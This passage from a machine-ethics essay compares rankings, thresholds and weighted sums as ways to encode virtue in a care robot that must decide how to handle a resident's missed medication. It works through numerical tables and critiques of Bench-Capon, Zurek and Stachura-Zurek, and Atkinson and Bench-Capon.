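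Still, a ranking resembles a trait in some ways. It stays the same across situations, so a robot that always puts safety first will be cautious about stairs and stoves as well as medicine. It can also capture part of the difference between real and apparent virtue. A trader who is honest only because honesty pays ranks profit above honesty, and behaves like an honest trader, who has the opposite ranking, until the two values conflict.

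Other traits are harder to express as rankings. Bench-Capon notes that prudence and courage are virtues, while timidity and recklessness are vices. A prudent person and a timid one may both rank safety above achievement, but they differ in how much achievement they will give up to avoid a small risk. Tolerance raises a different problem. A tolerant ant withholds punishment after the first offence and imposes it after the second, so no fixed ranking of justice and mercy describes him.

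Bench-Capon replies that the conception of virtue belongs to the designer, since a weakly ethical agent only has to behave as a virtuous person would. This answers the complaint that a ranking lacks feelings and motives well, because he never claims that the program has them. It is less effective against the problem of prudence and timidity, because prudent and timid people behave differently, and his standard is behaviour.

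Bench-Capon also concedes that his method is somewhat like consequentialism, since the program evaluates what its actions bring about. A consequentialist can rank values too, but Bench-Capon's orderings differ because they can distinguish the agent's own needs from other people's, which is how he defines selfishness and altruism. A utilitarian who counts everyone's benefit equally makes no such distinction. The care robot, however, has no needs of its own to rank, so a consequentialist designer could give it the same ranking of safety, autonomy and privacy, and it would make the same choices.

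## Encoding virtue as thresholds on values

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek represent a virtue as a set of minimum levels for values instead of a ranking. On their account, a discreet robot never chooses an action that takes the resident's privacy below a fixed level, however much safety the action could gain. They want people to be able to predict whether a device's decisions will be moral, as well as to hear the reasons afterwards. They think this matters most where mistakes can be extremely harmful, as with military devices.

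The model extends GVR, in which v(x) is the degree to which a situation x satisfies a value v. It adds three definitions:

- A virtue is a list of relevant values with a minimum level for each.
- A situation x satisfies a virtue if v(x) is at least as high as the minimum for every value v on that virtue's list.
- A situation is moral if it satisfies all the virtues.

A virtue places no restriction on values outside its list. For the care robot, the designer might declare the following virtues, with invented minimums:

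| | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Respect | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Discretion | | | 0.4 |

Sending the full record to the monitoring service (A) satisfies care and respect but not discretion, because its privacy score is only 0.3. Streaming the camera to the family (B) satisfies only care. Promising silence (D) does not satisfy care. Telling the nurse that the resident missed a dose (C) scores 0.5 on each value, so it satisfies all three virtues.

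### The rule of action

Passing the minimums does not settle what to do, because several options might pass. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek therefore revise GVR's rule for practical reasoning. The robot should perform an action if:

- the action satisfies all the virtues;
- the robot prefers it to remaining in the present state;
- the robot prefers it to every other available action that satisfies all the virtues.

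In the paper's prose, the last condition compares an action with every other available action, but the formula compares it only with those that satisfy the virtues. With equal weights, the robot prefers A to C, so under the prose version it could do neither, because A fails on discretion and C loses the comparison with A. Under the formula, A is excluded before the comparison, so the robot tells the nurse. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek presumably intend the formula, because they describe decisions that fail the virtues as "no-go zones".

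The preferences come from GVR's ordering of whole sets of degrees, so the designer still has to supply weights or something similar. The minimums determine which options are open, and the preferences determine which of those is chosen. This combination of filtering and maximizing would also repair a satisficing consequentialist program.

The comparison with the present state can have a strange effect. If the robot's preferences follow a weighted sum, it prefers C to doing nothing only when

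0.5s + 0.5a + 0.5p > 0.2s + 0.6a + 0.6p, which simplifies to 3s > a + p.

With weights of 1 for safety and 2 each for autonomy and privacy, doing nothing scores 2.6 and action C scores 2.5. The robot therefore does nothing, although the resident's safety is at 0.2, half the minimum that care requires, and C would raise it to 0.5. The rule tests the robot's actions against the virtues but doesn't test the state the resident stays in if the robot does nothing. A designer could fix this by dropping the comparison with doing nothing whenever the present state fails a virtue.

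### Practical wisdom and flourishing

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek identify phronesis with the model's entire reasoning mechanism, because it works out which decision satisfies all the virtues. They treat eudaimonia as a goal that a device either achieves or does not. They contrast this with treating it as a reward to maximize, which would make it only a direction to move in. They argue that if a virtuous life leads to flourishing, then a device whose decisions satisfy the virtues brings about flourishing for people.

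The reasoning mechanism seems to contain very little practical wisdom (phronesis). The philosopher Daniel Russell (2009), in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues*, argues that practical wisdom includes working out what a general aim, such as acting benevolently, amounts to in the case at hand. Before the robot compares 0.3 with 0.4, someone has to decide that sending a man's record to a monitoring service scores 0.3 for privacy. A practically wise person would be good at judging whether sending it is a betrayal or an ordinary part of looking after him, but this model takes that judgment as an input.

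The claim about eudaimonia is also too strong. A robot could meet every minimum for years while the resident remained lonely and miserable for reasons unrelated to the robot. The minimums limit what the robot may do to him, which is useful, but his flourishing depends on much more than how the robot treats him.

### Reducing the virtues to one row

Because an option must satisfy all the virtues, only the highest minimum for each value affects the decision. If one virtue requires at least 0.3 for privacy and another requires at least 0.4, any score that meets the second requirement also meets the first. The designer can therefore replace the whole list with one row:

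minimum(v) = the highest minimum that any virtue sets for v

An option satisfies all the virtues if and only if it meets every minimum in this row. For care, respect and discretion, the row is 0.4 each for safety, autonomy and privacy. The robot would make the same choices if the designer deleted the three virtues and kept the row.

Adding a virtue to the list can make the robot stricter or change nothing, but it can never permit something that another virtue forbids. Kindness, for example, could not excuse a small breach of honesty. Two designers could also disagree completely about which virtues there are and still build robots that behave identically, if their lists produced the same row.

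Once the minimums are set, the names of the virtues have no effect on the robot's choice, but they still help explain it. The robot can say that streaming the camera would be disrespectful and indiscreet, which a resident may find easier to understand than two numbers. The names may also help the designer decide where to set the minimums.

The reduction works only if every virtue applies all the time. If the designer wanted courage to apply only in emergencies, the robot would need one row for emergencies, another for ordinary days, and a way to tell the two apart. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's definitions contain no conditions on when a virtue applies.

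The satisficing planner also used a row of minimums as its value filter, in a model that Zurek and Stachura-Zurek developed with Wyner and presented as consequentialist. The virtue model improves on that filter by scoring whole situations instead of single propositions, and by separating a value's minimum from its importance. Neither improvement is specific to virtue ethics, so a consequentialist could adopt both.

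### When no option passes

If the designer sets the same minimum for all three values, only C passes when that minimum is above 0.3 and no higher than 0.5. C is the last option to fail as the minimum rises because its lowest score is higher than any other option's lowest score, which is also why maximin chooses it. At 0.6, no option passes, so the rule of action gives no recommendation.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave this case to a separate decision-making policy. They say it is not strictly a matter of virtue ethics, since it can arise under other theories too, and suggest that a designer could add an argument for choosing the lesser evil. However, different definitions of the lesser evil lead to different choices for the robot. The table shows how far each option falls short of 0.6.

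| | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy | Largest shortfall | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full record to monitoring service | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B: call family, stream camera | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: tell nurse only that he missed a dose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D: promise silence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest selects C. This is equivalent to lowering all three minimums together until an option passes, which happens at 0.5. The rule makes sense if the resident would much rather have three slight disappointments than one serious one.

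Choosing the smallest total shortfall produces a tie between A and C, at 0.3 each. If the minimum for safety were 0.61, C's total would rise to 0.31 and the robot would send the full record. If it were 0.59, C's total would fall to 0.29 and the robot would tell the nurse. It is hard to believe that anyone could set the minimum that precisely.

The designer could also rank the minimums and have the robot meet the most important ones first. If safety comes first, A and B remain. If autonomy comes next, only A remains, so the robot sends the full record. C can't win under any ranking, because it misses all three minimums, although only narrowly. Counting the minimums each option misses has the same drawback. C comes last, while sending the record (A) and promising silence (D) tie because each misses one.

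These policies also need different information. To test an option against a minimum, the robot only needs to know which of two levels of the same value is higher. Adding shortfalls across values requires comparable scales, as weighted sums do. If the designer squared every safety score and the minimum for safety, the same options would pass, but C's total shortfall would become 0.31 and the robot would choose A. Ranking the minimums avoids this problem, but the designer then needs a value ordering, which the thresholds were supposed to replace.

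The list of virtues could matter again if the robot set aside a whole virtue at a time. For example, care might require 0.6 for safety, respect 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for privacy, and discretion 0.6 for privacy. If the robot set aside discretion, A would pass, because only respect's lower minimum for privacy would still apply. A single row would not record that lower minimum.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek are right that other theories face the same problem. But the policy determines whether strangers receive a man's medical history or a nurse learns one fact, so choosing it is as much a moral decision as setting the minimums. A virtuous person should also be able to cope when every option is bad, and a model of virtue that doesn't cover these situations omits some of the cases where people most need practical wisdom.

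### Can a minimum express Aristotle's mean?

Aristotle thought that a virtue of character lies between a vice of deficiency and a vice of excess, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. A minimum threshold on a value excludes only the deficiency. An option that passes will still pass if any of its scores increases, so under this encoding an agent can never have too much of a value.

Minimums on several values can exclude some excesses indirectly, because an excess of one value often leaves too little of another. Option B is overprotective, and it fails because of its low scores for autonomy and privacy rather than its high score for safety. A designer could encode courage similarly, with a minimum for achievement to exclude cowardice and a minimum for safety to exclude rashness.

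This works only if the designer lists the value harmed by the excess and sets its minimum high enough. If the minimums for autonomy and privacy were both 0.2, B would pass. A robot that gave enough weight to safety would then choose B and pressure the resident over the camera.

An upper limit would exclude excess directly. A virtue would then specify a range for each value:

minimum ≤ v(x) ≤ maximum

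With a maximum of 0.85 for safety, B would fail even if the other minimums were very low, while A, at 0.8, could still pass. But B would then be rejected for making the resident too safe, which is not why anyone objects to it. The same maximum would also absurdly exclude a new pill dispenser that scored 0.95 for safety and 0.9 for both autonomy and privacy.

Safety is a good, but the robot can pursue it to excess. An upper limit therefore makes more sense for a measure of the robot's conduct, such as the number of reminders it gives each day, than for safety itself. A range of one to three reminders rules out both neglect and nagging, whereas a minimum of one would still allow forty. The designer could get a similar result by adding peace and quiet as a value, but would then have to score how much each reminder disturbs it.

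Upper limits suit some virtues particularly well. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, argues that the aim of modesty is only to avoid things such as boasting and drawing attention to oneself. A lower limit could represent this only if the designer reversed the scale and scored the absence of boasting.

When virtues set ranges, the list of virtues reduces to two rows, one with the highest minimum for each measure and one with the lowest maximum. Virtues can then contradict each other regardless of which options are available. If attentiveness requires at least four reminders a day and restraint allows at most three, no action could satisfy both. When virtues set only minimums that the scale can reach, an option with high enough scores would satisfy them all, so any conflict comes from the options available.

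A fixed range is still a crude version of Aristotle's mean. According to Russell, people must adjust their behaviour to complex situations to hit the mean. Three reminders to take medicine may be too many for a man who has clearly refused it and too few for someone with dementia. In Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's model, a minimum depends only on the virtue and the value, so any adjustment has to come from the scores. The designer could let the range vary with the situation, but would then have to write down how, and Aristotle's followers doubt that anyone can do this fully.

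### Virtue as being good enough

A minimum may seem too low a standard for virtue, since *arete* means excellence. K. G. Coleman had earlier described virtuous computational agents as ideal or excellent, and Zurek and Stachura-Zurek reply that their own agents are excellent because they fulfil the requirements. This seems to stretch the word, since meeting a minimum isn't usually called excellence. However, some philosophers think a person can be virtuous by being good enough.

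Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to the things it concerns in "an excellent (or good enough) way". She includes "or good enough" because virtue may be a threshold concept, especially in a world full of evil, catastrophe, neediness and conflict. Her later book *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* uses almost the same definition. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the demands on people are modest because human nature is frail and people may legitimately love themselves. Neither reason applies to a care robot, so a designer who sets low minimums for one needs some other justification, such as a lack of better options.

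Swanton applies a stricter standard to actions than to character. For her, an act is virtuous in one respect if it hits the target of the relevant virtue, and right if it is virtuous overall. She considers three interpretations of "virtuous overall": the best act possible, a good enough act, or an act that is merely not vicious. She prefers to reserve "right" for the best act and to call acts that are only good enough "all right". The thresholds of Zurek and Stachura-Zurek apply to decisions, so her definition of a virtue supports them less than it first appears to.

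Swanton also does not require a right act to satisfy every virtue. For her, an act that is just but weak, or friendly but unjust, can still be right if it is virtuous overall in that context. Option A fails only on discretion, so she could consider it right if the danger to the resident's heart made the disclosure appropriate. For Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, failing on that one virtue makes it immoral.

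It is therefore doubtful that Swanton supports satisficing about actions. Tucker once thought that she and Slote defended it, but later withdrew that interpretation. In *Satisficing and Perfectionism in Virtue Ethics* (2009), Swanton describes the problem as whether agents may knowingly choose less than the best action in their power. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's rule doesn't allow this among options that meet the minimums, because the robot must take the one it prefers. But the rule does require the robot to reject a preferred option that fails a minimum, as it does with A.

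Russell also treats virtue as a matter of having enough, calling it "a vague satis concept" (*satis* is Latin for "enough"), according to an article in Structure magazine. He accepts that nobody fully possesses even one virtue, so being virtuous must mean being virtuous enough. In *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues*, he adds that virtue comes in degrees, and that the ideal of the virtuous person gives the scale its meaning, whether or not anyone should aspire to it.

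This resembles a threshold, but Russell's threshold has no definite boundary. In the model of Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, a privacy score of 0.40 satisfies discretion and a score of 0.39 does not, although nobody can measure privacy that finely. A designer could represent the vagueness with a band from 0.35 to 0.45. Scores above the band would pass, scores below it would fail, and the robot would ask a person about any score within it. This would make the robot's decisions harder to predict, which is a drawback for Zurek and Stachura-Zurek.

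The standard for "good enough" could also depend on what is possible. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, which accepts an outcome above a fixed threshold, from comparative satisficing, which accepts an outcome reasonably close to the best available. The virtue model uses absolute levels. A comparative version might accept any option within 0.4 of the best available score on each value. The best score on each value is 0.9, so only C would pass.

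A comparative standard can also reject every option. If the robot required every score to be within 0.3 of the best score for that value, it would again reject all four options, because the best scores for safety and privacy belong to different options. Applying the standard to each option's total score always leaves at least one option, but it lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another.

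### A threshold for judging other agents

*Ethics, Prosperity and Society* (Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, 2020) used a threshold in a model of virtue ethics before Zurek and Stachura-Zurek did. It simulates whether agents benefit from behaving ethically. The agents use the threshold to judge one another, whereas the care robot would use one to choose its own actions.

The agents occupy a grid and usually play a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma with a random neighbour. Each agent chooses a level of cooperation from 0 to 1. Full cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 2 units and raises its partner's by 5, so two agents do better by cooperating with each other, but each does better still by accepting help and giving none. If the agents choose levels c₀ and c₁, the first receives 5c₁ − 2c₀.

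Every agent has an opinion of every other agent, also from 0 to 1. After a game, an agent updates its opinion of its partner in two ways:

- The virtue test raises the opinion by 0.004 if the partner cooperated at a level above 0.5, and lowers it by 0.004 otherwise.
- The utilitarian test raises the opinion by 0.002 if the total payoff of the two agents was above zero, and lowers it by 0.002 otherwise.

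The total payoff is 3(c₀ + c₁), which is above zero and passes the utilitarian test unless neither agent cooperates at all. The virtue test therefore determines whether an opinion rises or falls in nearly every game. Its exact threshold also matters. All opinions start at 0.5, and the virtue agents set their cooperation from their neighbours' opinions of the partner, so the earliest games have a cooperation level of exactly 0.5. This level fails the virtue test, and the opinions fall by 0.002.

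In 5 percent of interactions, an agent donates 20 units to a neighbour or steals 20 from one instead of playing the game. Each virtue agent has a fixed level of ethics, ε, which is the probability that it donates. It prefers to give to poor neighbours it thinks well of and to steal from rich ones it thinks badly of. By default, 80 percent of the population hears about the act, and those agents raise their opinion of a donor by 0.01 or lower their opinion of a thief by 0.03.

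Hegde and colleagues ran the simulation for 1,500 rounds with 250 agents at five levels of ethics, from 0.1 to 0.9. The least ethical agents were richer at first but much poorer in the end. The ethical agents overtook them after 88 rounds when donations and thefts changed opinions by the default amount, after 165 rounds when they changed opinions less, and after 54 rounds when they changed opinions more. Hegde and colleagues suggest that agents with good reputations did well because others cooperated with them more and stole from them less.

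They also varied whether society reacted more strongly to donations or to thefts. When donations had the larger effect on opinions, unethical agents had much to gain from becoming more ethical, while the most ethical had little to gain from improving further. When thefts had the larger effect, the pattern reversed. Hegde and colleagues conclude that rewarding good conduct may be a stronger incentive than punishing bad conduct. In another simulation, making only 10 of 100 agents more ethical steeply increased the whole society's wealth.

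These results depend heavily on assumptions about reputation. The agents reward others for being well regarded, and most of them hear about every donation and theft, so it is unsurprising that good conduct benefits an agent. The threshold probably contributes little. Agents judge donations and thefts without any threshold, and when Hegde and colleagues removed these acts, the gap between the richest and poorest agents after 1,500 rounds fell from about 4,000 units to about 500.

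Zurek and Stachura-Zurek find it unclear what a virtue is in this simulation. If it belongs to the action, they argue, the model could be an example of duty-based ethics. The agents' own choices are even further from virtue, because an agent with an ethics level of 0.9 still steals a tenth of the time, at random, and its level never changes. Hegde and colleagues propose agents that adjust their ethics level based on past interactions, and *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies moral agents that learn as they play repeated games.

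## Choosing among a weighted sum, an ordering and thresholds

Using the same scores, the care robot has now chosen each of its four options, depending on the choice rule and the designer's settings.

| Rule | Setting | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | equal weights | A: full record to monitoring service |
| Weighted sum | privacy 1.2, the others 1 | D: promise silence |
| Weighted sum | safety 10, the others 1 | B: call family, stream camera |
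| Lexicographic, comparing signs | safety, autonomy, privacy | A |
| Lexicographic, comparing degrees | safety, autonomy, privacy | B |
| Thresholds | 0.4 for each value | C: tell nurse only that he missed a dose |
| Thresholds | 0.6 for each value | none |

Most of this pattern comes from how each rule treats compensation, where a gain on one value makes up for a loss on another. A weighted sum always allows compensation, at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in safety makes up for a loss of 0.1 in privacy, whether the resident has plenty of privacy left or almost none.

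A lexicographic order that puts safety first lets any gain in safety, however small, compensate for any loss of autonomy, but never the reverse. Giving safety a very large weight in a sum has the same effect. For these four options, a weight of 10 is enough to rank them B, A, C, D, as the lexicographic comparison of degrees does.

With thresholds, a high score on one value can't make up for a score below the minimum on another. A's autonomy score is 0.5 above the minimum of 0.4, but A still fails because its privacy score is 0.1 below it. Thresholds don't restrict the choice among options that meet every minimum. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave that choice to the robot's preferences, which may let gains on one value offset losses on another as freely as a weighted sum does.

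### Do thresholds protect the other values?

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's main argument for thresholds over Bench-Capon's ordering is that thresholds stop a strong gain on one value from ruining another. A minimum of 0.4 does exclude B. But the argument works equally well against a weighted sum that favours safety heavily, so it isn't an objection to orderings in particular.

However, the argument is about how far a value falls, while a threshold tests only where it ends up. Suppose an option takes a resident's privacy score from 0.95 to 0.41. He loses more than half his privacy, but the option passes. If an option takes another resident's score from 0.42 to 0.39, he may not notice the difference, but the option fails.

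Thresholds can also block an option that improves one value without lowering any other. Suppose the robot could play the resident a recorded message from his doctor, which would raise his safety from 0.2 to 0.39 and leave his autonomy and privacy at 0.6. A safety of 0.39 is still below the minimum, so the model excludes the message, as it does B. If the nurse were off duty and C were unavailable, the robot would have no permitted action, and the resident's safety would stay at 0.2. A designer could fix this by excluding an option only when it lowers a value to a level below its minimum.

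The protection also depends on how high the designer sets the minimum. But an ordering of degrees does not protect the lower values, so Zurek and Stachura-Zurek have the stronger argument on this point.

### Satisficers and maximisers

Wyner and colleagues make a related argument that AATS+V can't express that a value is already satisfied enough. For example, one beer may make a person happier, but eight will give him a hangover. An agent that only looks for ways to promote happiness has no reason to stop after the first.

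Atkinson and Bench-Capon's labelling rules, which can include a level above which more of a good makes no difference, already address this. For some values an agent is a maximiser, so any rise promotes the value and any fall demotes it. For others it is a satisficer with a threshold T. If an action takes the level from N to M, then for a satisficer:

- the action promotes the value if N < T and M > N;
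- the action demotes the value if M < T and M < N;
- otherwise the action is neutral.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a worker who does eight hours a day for 10 an hour, so he earns 80 and has 16 hours free. His employer offers him a ninth hour, which would give him 90 and leave 15 hours free. If he maximises both money and leisure, the offer gets a plus for money and a minus for leisure, and he accepts it only if he ranks money above leisure.

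Now suppose he is a satisficer who needs 80 in income and 15 free hours. He already earns enough and would still have enough free time, so the extra money gets no plus and the lost hour gets no minus. He has no reason to accept and stays at eight hours, even if he ranks money above leisure.

A higher wage would not change his decision. At a rate of 12, he would earn 96 for the same eight hours, and a colleague who needed only 80 and maximised leisure could drop to seven hours and still earn 84. But if the employer cut the rate to 9, eight hours would bring in only 72, while nine would bring in 81. He would then accept the ninth hour, because it would promote money without taking his free time below 15. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price goes up. The change in pay makes no difference to a worker who maximises both values, because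 his ranking leads to the same choice at each rate.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon tabulate eight combinations of met and unmet thresholds for the original offer. Reversing the ranking of money and leisure changes the decision of the worker who maximises both in all eight. It changes the satisficer's decision in only one, where he falls short on both values whether or not he accepts. They conclude that value preferences may play a "secondary role" to reaching satisfactory levels, which is surprisingly close to their critics' view.

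Wyner and colleagues know about this mechanism but object that it is very complex and that it is hard to use for representing a value that need not go any higher. The second objection seems wrong, because the condition N < T represents such a value. If the first beer brings happiness up to its threshold, the second beer gets no plus. The eighth gets a minus if the designer's forecast includes a hangover that takes happiness below the threshold.

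The mechanism is less suited to representing excess as a vice. Bench-Capon treats food and drink as satisficers and calls seeking too much of them gluttony and drunkenness, but under the rules a drink beyond the threshold is neutral unless it harms something else.

The objection about complexity is partly right. The rules are short and need one number per value, as the thresholds of Wyner and colleagues do, but it is harder to say what happens when the signs conflict. Suppose the worker needs an income of 90 and 17 free hours, and has neither. Working a ninth hour would raise his income to 90 and cut his free time from 16 hours to 15. The rules give a plus for money and a minus for leisure, so a worker who ranks leisure first should refuse, but in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's table he accepts. They seem to assume that reaching one threshold matters more than falling further below another, but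 neither the rules nor the ranking includes this assumption. They also stipulate that agents will not fall below a threshold they already meet to improve on another value, even one they rank higher.

For the robot, the mechanism works well. If the resident is a satisficer for all three values, with thresholds of 0.4, the signs become:

| | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full record to monitoring service | + | = | − |
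| B: call family, stream camera | + | − | − |
| C: tell nurse only that he missed a dose | + | = | = |
| D: promise silence | − | = | = |

No option has a better sign than C on any value, so lexicographic choice now selects C under all six orderings, whereas it selected C under none of them with the original signs or with the degrees. The lexicographic step is still needed, because a value-based argumentation framework that ranks safety first would leave A, B and C tied, as before.

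If C is unavailable, an ordering with safety first and autonomy second selects A despite its minus for privacy, while thresholds of 0.4 rule out every remaining option. A satisficer treats a fall below the threshold as an objection that a higher value can override, whereas Zurek and Stachura-Zurek rule the option out.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's rule about thresholds the agent already meets would also exclude A and B, since both take privacy from 0.6 to below 0.4. But it would permit the doctor's message, which raises safety from 0.2 to 0.39 without lowering any other value. It is therefore a better rule for the robot than a plain ordering or a plain set of minimums, because it protects the resident from the losses that worry Zurek and Stachura-Zurek without blocking a harmless improvement.

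### How each rule goes wrong

An ordering typically fails by letting a trivial difference on the top value decide the choice. B leads A by 0.1 in safety, the top value, while A leads B by 0.7 in autonomy, and the robot chooses B. The obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties. If differences of up to 0.1 count as ties, A and B tie on safety, and the robot chooses A because it scores higher on autonomy.

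This remedy creates a new problem when there are more options. Suppose the robot has three, and safety comes first:

| | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.64 | 0.70 |

P and Q tie on safety, so Q beats P on autonomy. Q and R also tie on safety, so R beats Q on autonomy. But P is 0.16 safer than R, too large a difference to count as a tie, so P beats R. Every option loses to another, so the robot has no best choice.

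Thresholds work badly when an option falls just short of a minimum. Suppose the nurse shares an office, and the risk that a colleague overhears lowers C's privacy score from 0.50 to 0.39. With minimums of 0.4, C is now unacceptable, and would be even if it scored 0.99 for safety and autonomy. No other option had passed, so the robot has none left.

A weighted sum sets no minimum for any value, so it can let one fall to zero. With equal weights, A would still outscore C, by 1.7 to 1.5, if A's privacy score were 0. If these were the only two options, the robot would make the man's whole medical record public instead of telling one nurse one fact. The designer can't solve this by choosing weights that put C first among the original four options, because no such weights exist.

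The sum handles small scoring errors better. If the designer misjudges a score by 0.01, the option's total changes by only 0.01 times that score's weight. The robot may pick the wrong option, but that option will be almost as good by the designer's standard. Under an ordering or thresholds, an error of the same size can switch the robot between two very different options, such as respecting a refusal and putting the man on camera.

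### What information the rules require

The rules also differ in how much the designer has to find out.

| Rule | Within each value | Between values |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, signs | whether each option raises or lowers the value | a ranking |
| Lexicographic, degrees | the order of the options | a ranking |
| Thresholds | which options reach the cut-off point | nothing |
| Weighted sum | scores whose equal steps mean equal amounts | a weight for each value |

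A weighted sum depends on more than the order of the scores. If the designer replaced every safety score with its square root, the options would keep the same order on safety. The lexicographic rules would give the same answers, and so would the thresholds if the designer converted the minimum in the same way. But with equal weights, D's total would be about 2.12 and A's about 2.09, so the sum would make the robot promise silence instead of sending the record.

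Weights are hard to justify too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* that an agent has to express every value in terms of a single one to quantify its preferences. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They measure utility as the change from 1, the payoff a player can guarantee by defecting.

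A player who cares only about her own money should defect. Suppose she also cares about the other player's money, at half the weight of her own, and p is the probability that he cooperates. Then:

- cooperating has an expected utility of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p;
- defecting has an expected utility of 3.5p.

Cooperating is better as long as p is below two-thirds. If she gives his money 70 percent of the weight of her own, cooperating is better whatever he is likely to do. Few people could say whether a stranger's money matters to them 50 or 70 percent as much as their own, but a weighted sum requires that figure. A ranking doesn't, but it can't distinguish the two cases, because her money matters more to her than his in both.

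Setting a threshold may still require comparing values, although thresholds seem the easiest of the three to obtain. The resident can probably say who may see his medical record without comparing privacy with safety. But if he learned that his limit ruled out the one service that could save his life, he might well want to change it, because a sensible minimum for privacy depends partly on how much it sacrifices other values.

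Thresholds also do not determine how the robot should compare the options that pass. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek say this problem is not trivial and needs further work.

### Combining minimums with an ordering

An ordering can fill that gap. The designer sets a minimum for each value, discards the options that fail, and compares the rest lexicographically. With minimums of 0.3, A and C remain. If safety comes first, the robot chooses A, which scores 0.8 for safety to C's 0.5.

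This rule needs only cut-off points and ranks, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much safety is worth a given amount of privacy. It is also compatible with Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's model. The two sides disagree about which device represents virtue, but a program can use both.

The result depends heavily on the minimum. Keeping safety first and using the same minimum for all three values gives:

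| Minimum | Options that pass | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | A, B, C, D | B |
| above 0.1, up to 0.2 | A, B, C | B |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | A, C | A |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | C | C |
| above 0.5 | none | none |

The ranking of values is the same in every row, but depending on the row, the robot streams video of the man, sends his record to strangers or tells the nurse one fact. The combination also keeps the weaknesses of both parts. If the minimum privacy score is 0.3, A exactly meets it, and a score of 0.29 would make the robot choose C. If the minimum is 0.2, B passes and is chosen because its safety score is 0.1 higher.

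Finishing with a weighted sum would make a low minimum less dangerous. With a minimum of 0.2 and equal weights, the robot would choose A over B by 2.0 to 1.3. But the designer would again need fully comparable scores. A designer who trusts the minimums but not the scores should finish with an ordering, and one who trusts only the scores should finish with a sum.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest another combination, based on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. The agent prefers actions that avoid a loss and uses its ranking of values only to break ties. Mary, who would be unhappy living apart from her partner, would turn down the job in Australia even if she ranked money above happiness, because moving risks a loss of happiness and staying only gives up a gain in money.

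With the original signs, this rule would make the robot do nothing, even though the resident's safety is only 0.2, because all four options demote at least one value and staying in the present state demotes none. With the satisficer signs, C promotes safety and demotes nothing, so the robot tells the nurse. Loss aversion is therefore much more useful here when the designer first specifies which losses are large enough to count.

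### Which approach suits which system?

Bench-Capon recommends different ethical approaches for different kinds of problem. He thinks fixed rules are enough for small systems in which the designer can foresee every situation, such as an electronic marketplace that offers its users only legal moves. For larger problems that are still well defined, he recommends consequentialism, because a program can search far ahead. For problems too ill-defined for the designer to foresee, he recommends virtue ethics, because the program will need information and arguments from others.

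A home is closer to the last case, because no designer can foresee every visitor or new prescription. Bench-Capon admits that accepting arguments from others also exposes the program to lies and threats. The program has to judge whom to believe and how risky an action is, and he says this extra reasoning may not be very reliable.

His recommendation applies only if the designer implements virtue ethics using argumentation. Most of the benefit comes from the argumentation. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's model also encodes virtue, but it has no procedure for revising a score when the resident says that his doctor has stopped the medicine. It therefore handles an ill-defined situation no better than a consequentialist program with the same scores.

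Atkinson and Bench-Capon also combine argumentation with consequentialism by turning the expected utilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma into arguments. An adviser might tell a player to cooperate because she values both players' money equally. She could object that this overvalues the other player's money, and the adviser could reply that cooperating is still better if she values his money at 70 percent of her own. If she thinks even that is too much, they can discuss how likely he is to cooperate and bring in evidence that he is a relative or a teammate. The calculation is an ordinary weighted sum, but users can challenge it and bring in outside information, as they can with Bench-Capon's virtue-based program.

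Bench-Capon also claims that virtue-based programs give better explanations when things go wrong. He imagines a chess program that can force a draw but will lose to best play if it tries to win. It takes the draw, although its team needs a win. A consequentialist program's only explanation would be that it maximized its expected utility, and its designer may never have considered team matches. If the program used argumentation, a teammate could have given it the argument that the team needed a win. If it still took the draw because it ranked its own record above the team's success, people could identify the fault as selfishness.

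Argumentation again makes the teammate's contribution possible, but the diagnosis comes from the ordering. An ordering makes it explicit that one value prevails over another, while in a sum the same preference may be spread over many weights. An ordering also makes it easier to accept new arguments. If the resident objects that the camera invades his privacy, the program needs only the rank of privacy. With a sum, someone would first have to turn his objection into a number.

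Part of Bench-Capon's advice therefore depends on his encoding of virtue as a ranking, because rankings work well with argumentation. It doesn't depend on virtue ethics itself, since a consequentialist could use the same ranking. But argumentation does not make the ranking safe. If the resident's only objection to the camera is that it invades his privacy, a robot that ranks safety first can consider the objection and still stream the video.

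## Encoding virtue as a learned disposition

Someone has to write down the weights, ranking or minimums before the robot starts working with residents. Many virtue ethicists doubt that anyone can write virtue down this way. Aristotle observed that no young person has practical wisdom, because it concerns particular cases, which people learn about only through experience. He also held that people are born with the capacity for virtue and fully develop it through habit.

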